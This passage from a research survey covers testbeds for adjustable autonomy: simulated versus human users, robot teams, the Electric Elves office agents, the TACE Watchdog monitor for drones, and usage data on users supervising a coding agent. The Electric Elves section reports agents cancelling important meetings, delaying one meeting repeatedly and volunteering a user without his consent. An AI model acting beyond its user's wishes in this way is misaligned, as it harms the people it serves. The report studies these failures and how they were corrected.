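| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 15.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 21.7% |

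A3 beat A1 with every simulated user, and GPT-4.1 scored lowest when it also played the user. This is fairly good evidence that using the same model for agent and user didn't inflate the gains. But the choice of user changed GPT-4.1's score by 13.3 points, slightly more than the 11.7 points it gained from having the default user rather than no user. The judge was always GPT-4.1, so this check can't rule out a biased judge. The paper describes a planned human audit of 600 judged items but gives no results from it.

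The simulated user's personality mattered even more. Wu and colleagues gave each domain three personas; those for coding were a novice, a senior reviewer and an impatient "speed hacker". Changing the persona moved Pass@1 by up to 22 points in coding, 33 in research and 63 in bargaining, but by less than 7 in the three service domains. The bargaining figure is partly expected, because a hard bargainer makes a deal harder for any agent to reach, but it is more than twice the 25.9 points that GPT-4.1 gained in bargaining by having a human take part. A benchmark with a single persona therefore measures how well an agent works with that kind of user.

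All five agents date from 2024 or 2025 and are much less capable than those in use in late 2026. Newer agents will solve more of these tasks alone, leaving less for a human to add, but they may also make better use of what the human tells them. The low A1 scores therefore can't be used to estimate how much help a current agent needs.

### The least help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose measuring that need directly with what they call an assisted evaluation. The tester chooses a pass mark and first runs the agent without help. If the agent fails, a standby user offers approvals in the next round, then feedback, then closer collaboration, and logs every intervention. The agent's level is the one at which it first passes.

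If the pass mark is 80%, an agent that scores 62% alone, 71% with approvals and 84% with feedback would be at level 3. Starting with no help can take five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects and moving up or down from there.

The procedure is a sketch and has not been tried. Its main advantage is that it would produce results for several fixed levels on the same tasks, which a study of switching needs as baselines. But it assumes that more help never hurts, and HAS-Bench's broken tasks suggest that it can. Repeated rounds also give a weak agent more chances to pass by luck. If it has a 30% chance of doing so in each of five independent rounds, it has an 83% chance of passing at least once. A tester could guard against this by confirming the level on fresh tasks.

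The helper affects the outcome too. An expert might get the agent past the threshold with one hint, while a novice would need to do half the work. The testers would have to limit what the helper may say, or the level would describe the agent and helper together rather than the agent alone.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to work without its user, separately from how capable it is, but the least help an agent needs to pass a test depends heavily on its capability. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, the procedure mostly measures self-sufficiency, whereas adjustable autonomy changes self-directedness.

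Researchers use the word "autonomy" loosely, as one study of office work shows. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) extended TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace with file storage, chat and an issue tracker. An agent running on GPT-4o did 12 finance tasks, such as checking whether the beneficiaries listed in a client database matched a trust deed. Each task had a "high-autonomy" brief that described the result and a "low-autonomy" brief that also specified the steps, file locations and output format.

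| Brief | Tasks completed | Checkpoints passed | Average steps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | 2 of 12 | 24 of 49 (49.0%) | 10.8 | $0.137 |
| Low autonomy | 4 of 12 | 34 of 49 (69.4%) | 12.3 | $0.124 |

All ten extra checkpoints came from four tasks, in which the agent with the shorter brief had often failed to find or open the right files. The detailed brief made no difference on tasks that depended on sending messages or arranging meetings, because the agent still couldn't get the other software to work.

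This is useful evidence that clear instructions help, but weak evidence about adjustable autonomy. No decision passed to a person during the task, and the brief changed both what the agent knew and how much it could decide. A more direct test would give both agents the same file locations and vary only who chooses the method.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Simulated users are cheap and always available, so an experimenter can run thousands of conversations overnight. But the results may lack external validity, meaning they may not apply to people, and Wu and colleagues didn't compare their simulated users with people. Four reviewers checked a sample of 79 scenarios, with three reviewers judging each scenario, and approved 91.1% overall, but this shows only that the scenarios were sensible.

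Some researchers ask people to rate how realistic the messages are. For *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, two graduate students rated messages from 150 conversations per use case. Their rankings agreed moderately well, with correlations from 0.47 for consistency with the user's goal to 0.66 for human-likeness. Such ratings can reveal stilted language, but they can't show whether an agent would have succeeded with a real person, because a message can sound human and still be far too helpful.

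Two studies replaced the simulated user in τ-bench with people and kept the agent the same. The larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), had 451 people play the customer on all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. It then ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

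Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than people did. GPT-4o's conversations show some of the differences.

| Share of the user's turns that were | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to give names, order numbers and dates all at once, while people often made the agent ask for them. Four models trained specifically to imitate users instead lowered the agent's success rate below its rate with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to poor instruction-following rather than realism.

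The second study, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, covers more kinds of people and fewer tasks. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, according to how often the agent succeeded with a simulated user in five runs. They measured the gap as

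*G* = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|,

where *hᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the success rates with people and with the simulated user at difficulty level *i*, and *wᵢ* is that level's share of the human conversations.

For American participants, *G* was 15.1 points. The overall success rates were much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% with the simulated user, because the errors partly cancelled. On the hardest tasks, the success rate was 30.8% with people and zero with the simulated user, but on moderately difficult tasks it was lower with people.

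Some of that pattern may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. If an agent failed a task five times out of five, it probably had some bad luck, so it would tend to do better on any new attempt, with a person or a simulated user. Running the simulated user again on the chosen tasks would show how much of the gap remains. Chance also affects the larger study. When Zhou and colleagues applied a similar measure to separate groups of people, the groups differed by about 8 points, and GPT-4o differed from people by about 10. On that measure, GPT-4o predicted success rates nearly as well as another group of people would, despite its unrealistic style.

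In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the gap *G* was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent completed 50.6% of the first group's tasks and 39.4% of the second's. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates differed by nearly 19 points, though one of the groups had only 22 people. A laboratory that tests a switching policy only on simulated users could miss that the policy fails for a whole group of operators.

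The causes of failure also differed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and the agent alone for 24.5%. With simulated users, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. A designer who relied on the simulation would spend too much effort on the agent's own mistakes and too little on misunderstandings between user and agent.

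Prompts can change how a simulated user behaves, with mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the simulated user to be less polite narrowed the gap for some groups. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulated user's habits became more human, but an overall index of similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

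### What this means for rankings

A simulated user can change the ranking of agents if it helps some more than others, whereas raising every score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose agent X succeeds 80% of the time when the user volunteers all the information it needs and 50% when it has to ask, while agent Y succeeds 74% and 66% of the time. With a simulated user who volunteers everything in nine conversations out of ten, X wins by 77% to 73%. With people who do so in three out of ten, Y wins by 68% to 59%.

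These figures are invented, but the problem is especially relevant to switching policies. A simulated user who supplies every detail at the start makes asking questions look useless, and one who answers instantly and patiently makes questions seem to place no burden on the user. Both human studies used one agent for their main results, so they show how far scores can move but not whether rankings change. Seshadri and colleagues found that replacing one simulated user with another moved GPT-4o's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. If two published scores come from different simulated users and differ by less than that, they are weak grounds for ranking the agents.

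τ-bench's success criterion adds more uncertainty. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as successes. Some of the first kind are probably cases where the agent correctly refused a request that broke the rules, or where the customer didn't notice a mistake in the database. A testbed should keep both measures and look at the conversations where they disagree.

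Zhou and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise in which researchers compare many agents with simulated users, then have people repeat a subset of tasks that covers every domain and difficulty, and report whether the ranking holds. The subset can't be very small. With one human conversation per task on 165 tasks, the difference between two agents that each succeed about 65% of the time has a standard error of about 5 points, so researchers could easily miss a real difference of less than 10 points. Three conversations per task reduce the standard error to about 3 points.

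For adjustable autonomy, the people in that smaller set also need to be able to approve an action with a button, take over the work, or leave a request unanswered for ten minutes while they do something else. Customers in τ-bench can't do any of these. A study of handovers would have to compare people and simulated users on those behaviours, for instance by inserting some bad actions among the requests for approval and counting how many each group approves.

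## From simulation to physical robots and working systems

Replacing a simulated user with a person makes a test more realistic, but the passenger's flight is still imaginary, so the agent's mistakes don't make anyone miss a plane. A testbed result carries over to another setting only if its cause is also present there. If a switching policy helped because the operators were overloaded, it should help other overloaded operators, even with a very different machine. But a policy that helped because the simulation always gave the drone its correct position may fail on a real drone with a poor satellite signal.

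### Two kinds of fidelity

Physical fidelity is how closely a testbed looks, sounds and moves like the real thing. Psychological fidelity is how closely it makes the same mental demands, such as dividing attention or deciding with incomplete information. A testbed can have either without the other. A flight simulator with perfect scenery has little psychological fidelity if the pilot has only one thing to watch. MATB looks nothing like an aircraft, but its users have to neglect one gauge to attend to another, much as pilots do.

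The research question determines which kind matters.

| Question | Physical fidelity needed | Psychological fidelity needed |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the robot get stuck on its own? | High, because dust, slipping wheels and sensor noise cause the failures | Low, because nobody has to respond |
| When should an overloaded operator get help? | Low | High |
| What should the display show at a handover? | Moderate, because the display must match what real sensors provide | High |
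| Will this crew do better with this robot? | High | High |

Asiala and colleagues make a similar distinction about how relevant a task should be to real work. They suggest that basic research on what makes people trust an agent may need only moderate relevance, while a test of one technology for one job may need a great deal. They have no scale for relevance, so a laboratory has to argue for it case by case.

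Most research is done in less realistic settings. According to Chen and colleagues, O'Neill and others reviewed 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems and found that most took place in laboratories and had limited real-world applicability.

### Operators, time and consequences

Students are easy to recruit and may be good enough for a simple task, but they are a poor choice when the job takes a long time to learn. In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, Sellner, Heger and colleagues had planned to use newcomers to control a team of three robots. After 14 hours of training, they were still three times slower than experts. With operators that slow, almost any policy that leaves the robots in charge would look good.

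The group used two of its own project members instead. They had the necessary skill, but people who helped build a system know its weaknesses and probably want it to succeed. Trained operators from outside the project would be better, if there are any.

Short sessions don't reveal effects that take weeks to develop, including boredom, habits and justified distrust. Six missions in STAR-SKY were enough for pilots to learn the controls but too few for them to become complacent about the AI.

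Simulators also lack real consequences, which could bias results in either direction. An operator might take over a real drone sooner for fear of a crash, or later for fear of being blamed if it crashed under manual control. Experimenters can deduct points or money for a simulated collision, but they can't easily reproduce blame.

### Rescue in simulation

USARSim, a simulator of urban search and rescue built on the Unreal game engine, is more physically realistic than a block-moving game. Its robots have weight and can get stuck, and its buildings include copies of the rescue arenas where real robots compete. In a search-and-rescue experiment by Jijun Wang and colleagues, people managed several robots, either controlling them manually or letting them coordinate among themselves. The results strongly favoured coordination.

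Coordination of this kind depends on each robot tracking its own position, which is much easier in a simulator than it was for the real robot that Crandall and colleagues tested in a condemned building. An experimenter can add sensor noise in USARSim, as Chiou and colleagues did in their simulation, but only the kinds of noise that someone has anticipated.

DEFACTO, a disaster simulation used with Los Angeles firefighters, is designed more for psychological fidelity. *The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) describes it as a training tool for incident commanders, who are in charge of the teams at a fire or an attack. A person plays the commander, and software agents play the fire engines and police cars. Schurr later led the AFAR airport study.

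A fire commander's job is easier to simulate than a driver's because much of it is deciding where to send each team based on incomplete reports, which a computer can reproduce without a real fire. Firefighters also know tactics that students don't. A student might send every engine to the nearest fire, while a firefighter might give up a burning building to protect the one next door. A policy tuned on students would then hand over the wrong decisions to firefighters.

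One aim was to replace the rigid rules for sharing decisions that, according to *The DEFACTO System for Human Omnipresence to Coordinate Agent Teams* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues), limited the performance of earlier teams. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008), a later paper from the same group, describes two further difficulties. The first is that a person and a team of agents may have very different pictures of the situation and so make inconsistent decisions. For example, a commander might send an engine to a fire that the agents know is out. The second is that nobody knows in advance how long the person's actions will take. Blocks World for Teams can produce the first problem on a small scale, but a missed deadline there has no consequence like a fire spreading.

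### Three robots and a steel frame

Sellner and colleagues had three robots assemble a square frame from four beams and four connectors. One robot carried the cameras, a crane held each connector still, and a third robot used its arm to push the beams into the connectors. The connectors stood on casters to roughly imitate weightlessness, so they rolled away unless the crane braced them.

The experiment compared four modes, with one beam as the unit of work.

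| Mode | What the operator did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Nothing | 24 |
| System-initiative | Helped only when the robots asked | 32 |
| Mixed-initiative | Helped when asked and could step in at any time | 40 |
| Teleoperation | Controlled all the robots throughout | 24 |

This design includes both fixed-level baselines, full autonomy and teleoperation, which many studies lack. The robots alone succeeded 75% of the time and took 7.3 minutes on average. Teleoperation succeeded 96% of the time but took 12 to 15 minutes, depending on the operator. With either kind of switching, the average time was close to that of full autonomy, and the workload was about half that of teleoperation. The times and workload scores exclude failed runs. Success rates generally rose with the amount of human involvement.

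The difference in reliability compounds over the four sides of a square. If each side succeeds independently, the robots would finish a whole square unaided about 32% of the time, and a teleoperator about 85%. But the samples are small: the rates imply 18 successes out of 24 for full autonomy and 23 out of 24 for teleoperation, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The evidence that switching saves time compared with teleoperation is much stronger than the evidence about reliability.

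The comparison between the two switching modes is confounded because the runs differed in operator attention as well as in who could start a change. In system-initiative runs, operators did another task with their screens off until the robots called. In mixed-initiative runs, they watched the robots constantly.

Robots also can't ask for help with failures they don't detect. In the system-initiative mode, one operator succeeded no more often than the robots did alone, and Sellner and colleagues note that little improvement is likely if the robots recognize few of their failures. This problem would not appear in a simulator that reports every failure to the switching policy.

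The hardware also affected how the researchers divided the work. The final gap between beam and connector was about as small as the error in the camera robot's measurements, so the software sometimes couldn't tell whether a beam was in. The researchers therefore split most tasks into acting and monitoring, and either the person or the software could do each part. A person could watch the video to judge whether the beam was in while the robot pushed. When the camera robot lost sight of a marker, the person could act instead, pointing the camera while the software reported when it recognized the marker. In a simulator with perfect position data, the researchers would have had little reason to separate acting from monitoring.

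### Deciding when to call the operator

The robots decided whom to give a task by comparing expected times. The expected time if the robot tries next is

*E* = *p s* + (1 − *p*)(*f* + *r*),

where *p* is its chance of success, *s* and *f* are the average times of a successful and a failed attempt, and *r* is the expected time to finish after a failure, with the better party making the next attempt. The software makes the same calculation for the operator and picks the smaller result.

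Suppose a robot's attempt takes 60 seconds if it works and 100 if it fails, and the operator can always do the job in 110. With a 70% chance of success, letting the robot try first takes 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (100 + 110) = 105 seconds on average, so the robot should try. With a 60% chance, the average rises to 120 seconds, so the robot should call the operator immediately.

The figures came from records of each party's earlier attempts, updated during the work. New operators improve quickly, so the software used a learning curve to predict how long their next attempt would take. The curve usually levelled off after 15 to 20 attempts at a task.

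Three flaws in this policy appeared in use. An operator who handed back a task usually got it again immediately, because the estimates hadn't changed. A party that took over just before a job ended got credit for a very fast finish. The software also didn't track whether the operator was already busy, so several robots could ask for help at once and then wait. This last flaw would never appear with one robot and one operator.

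Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, used a Markov model to predict the performance of a three-robot assembly team, and their experimental results supported the model. Such a model can help a laboratory choose which conditions to test on real robots when time on them is scarce.

Sellner and colleagues also measured how long a person needs to understand a call for help. Thirty-two people played a video game between trials. In each trial, they saw a still image or a 5-, 10- or 20-second clip of a failed docking and picked the cause from seven options. The study used four different displays.

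People answered fastest after 5 to 10 seconds of video from the camera robot with a simple diagram beside it. They were most accurate after 20 seconds, and with extra camera views. Part of the delay with long clips came from the test design, because timing began when the clip started and nobody could answer until it ended. The times also exclude the repair, so a quick wrong diagnosis might lose more time than it saves.

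### Electric Elves: seven months in an office

Electric Elves was a working system at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. Friday's hardest regular decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. It could ask the user, who usually knew better but might not answer.

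*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* describes a first version that learned from examples what its user would choose and which decisions to leave to the user. Early tests were promising. In daily use, however, Friday waited indefinitely for answers while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had it act alone after five minutes without a reply, which led to worse mistakes:

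- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- The researcher Milind Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

A test that scored each decision separately could have missed the third mistake, because each five-minute delay correctly followed a rule Friday had learned. The delays became a nuisance to other people because they were repeated.

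The researchers solved this by planning a sequence of transfers in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, *H*(5)*A* means the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent does. *D* stands for a change in coordination, such as postponing the meeting, so *HDA* means the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting to gain time, and finally makes the decision itself.

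The expected utility of a strategy is

*EU* = ∫ *P*(*t*) [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*,

where *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a decision at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has control then, and *W*(*t*) is the cost of having waited that long. For a strategy that gives the user until time *T*, this becomes

*EU* = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) [*Q*ᵤ(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *R* [*Q*ₐ(*T*) − *W*(*T*)],

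where *R* is the chance that the user hasn't answered by *T*, and the subscripts stand for the user and the agent. Postponing the meeting subtracts a fixed amount but makes the waiting that follows cheaper.

Suppose a user's decision is worth 10 points, Friday's is worth 5, and every minute of waiting subtracts 0.2 points. If the user is at a desk and answers in 5 minutes on average, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points, so Friday should ask. If the user is out and takes an hour on average, asking and waiting for the answer is worth 10 − 12 = −2 points, so Friday should decide alone.

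With a constant cost per minute and a steady chance of an answer, an agent that is right to ask is also right to keep waiting, because every minute looks like the last. In a real meeting the cost accelerates as more people arrive and sit idle, so Friday should eventually take control back. The researchers calculated these utilities for Electric Elves, assuming that the cost of waiting grows exponentially:

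| Situation | Friday decides at once | User decides, no time limit | User first, then Friday | User first, then a postponement, then Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

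The huge negative numbers come from the assumed exponential growth and are unrealistic for any meeting. The useful result is that the best strategy depends on where the user is, and a single five-minute limit does not account for this.

### What only deployment could supply

The model needs realistic response times, which only people with other things to do can provide. Users took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device and about two days to say whether they wanted to give a presentation. Someone waiting in a laboratory for the next request would answer in seconds.

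The other quantities were mostly assumptions. The researchers assumed that the user's decisions were between about as good as Friday's and ten times as good, and they also estimated the harm caused by delay. They learned from deployment that cancelling a meeting with a director is a serious mistake, but not how serious in numerical terms. A laboratory could estimate decision quality by going through the logs with users afterwards and asking which of Friday's decisions they would have reversed.

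Ten people used the new version between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday made at least half of those delays on its own. The new version never repeated any of the four kinds of mistake. Users could also set hard limits, such as forbidding Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. The researchers added these limits after finding that people wanted to influence when they would get control.

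Some users started arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting. The policy had changed the behaviour it was meant to predict. A simulated user with fixed habits would never adapt this way, and a one-hour experiment would probably be too short to reveal it.

This is good evidence that the strategies worked well enough for daily life, but weaker evidence that they caused the improvement. The researchers switched all users from one version to another, without a control group that kept the old version or a baseline with a fixed level of autonomy. The users were also members of the research group, who may have been unusually patient with the software and good at working around it.

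The researchers could still use the logs for one comparison afterwards, between the full planning software and a simple rule for choosing presenters. Conditions in this task varied so little that the rule needed only three lines of code. When the researchers replayed the records of three auctions, each lasting several days, they found that the rule would have closed each one within a few hours of the time the planning software chose. Replay works here because the closing time hardly affects the bids that came before it. It would be much less reliable for meetings, where a different request might have got a different answer.

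### Real aircraft and imaginary hazards

A steering error by a self-directed aircraft can kill someone. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built a system called TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments) to test such aircraft in real flight without exposing them to real hazards.

*Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes the three parts. The live part is the actual vehicle, the virtual part is simulated vehicles that people control, and the constructive part is simulated vehicles that software controls. TACE sends data about the simulated vehicles to the aircraft's decision software as if the aircraft's own sensors had detected them. For the pylon drone, an experimenter could place a simulated crane beside a real line and see whether the drone stops for it in real wind.

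A separate program on board, the Watchdog, checks the aircraft against limits that the test director sets, such as a boundary or a maximum bank angle. If the aircraft exceeds a limit, the Watchdog takes control from the decision software and commands the autopilot directly. The test can still continue, because the Watchdog can send the aircraft to circle at a safe point while the director decides whether to resume, repeat the scenario or go on to the next. A person on the ground can also take over.

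After flights at the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center, the team moved to Edwards Air Force Base. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) reports ten scenarios there, using small hand-launched aircraft called Lynx. In one, two aircraft searched for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it, the other flew over to help and came too close, so the Watchdogs sent them to separate holding points. Other scenarios involved lost radio links, forbidden areas and the aircraft's own limits. The Watchdog ran on its own processor so a crash of the decision software couldn't disable it.

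TACE would give an adjustable autonomy experiment real flight dynamics and radio links with repeatable events, but it can't test whether a camera would recognize a crane, because the data reach the software without passing through the lens. In the published flights, the team deliberately provoked violations it had planned for. The flights are good evidence that the Watchdog responds to those violations, but they don't show how often it raises false alarms or misses dangers.

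The Watchdog also adds a third party to every transfer of control. Suppose two aircraft close at 20 metres per second, the operator gets a warning at 300 metres, and the Watchdog steps in at 200. The operator then has five seconds to react, and the results can't distinguish someone who would have reacted in six seconds from someone who would never have reacted. The experimenter should log such runs as interrupted rather than failed, and make imaginary hazards approach slowly enough to give the operator time to react. The Watchdog could also wait longer when the hazard is imaginary, since a collision with it does no damage.

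### What records of AI agents reveal

Companies that run AI agents can observe far more people than any laboratory can. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, examines the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. Claude Code users approve each action manually by default, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. They can also interrupt the agent during a turn, which is the work it does between one stop and the next.

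| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each step beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it suggests that a testbed with only an approval button would omit interruption, the method that experienced users rely on more.

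The records can also make a testbed's events more realistic. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements midway, although benchmarks of changing requests concentrate on this kind. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation.

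Long stretches of independent work are rare. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, though the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A one-hour laboratory session fits about 80 turns of median length, so most sessions would include none of the very long turns, where a lapse in supervision could do the most damage. The data also come from older agents than those in use in late 2026.

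### Why usage data can't replace an experiment

Automatic approval could rise with experience because of who keeps using the agent, rather than because people become more trusting. Suppose 100 people start, of whom 20 always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 15 of the first group and 20 of the second are still using the agent after 750 sessions, the share who approve automatically has risen from 20% to 43% without anyone changing their behavior. This effect could be large here. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Following the same people over time would remove this problem, but not the others.

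Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correction. The default setting pushes new users towards approving by hand, so part of the change may be people discovering an option they would have liked from the start. The agent also changed during the period. Claude sorted the reasons and tasks, with checks against internal data where possible, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations.

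More fundamentally, the records show what people did at the level of autonomy they chose, but not what would have happened at another level. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Fewer interventions might have contributed to the higher success rate, but it is at least as likely that a better agent needed fewer. Counts of interruptions also don't show whether they came in time.

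An experiment could settle some of this by randomly giving half of new users automatic approval as the default, then comparing how much work each group later had to undo. A fair comparison would keep people in their assigned groups even if they changed the setting. The company could still require manual approval for irreversible actions, which made up only 0.8% of its sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents.
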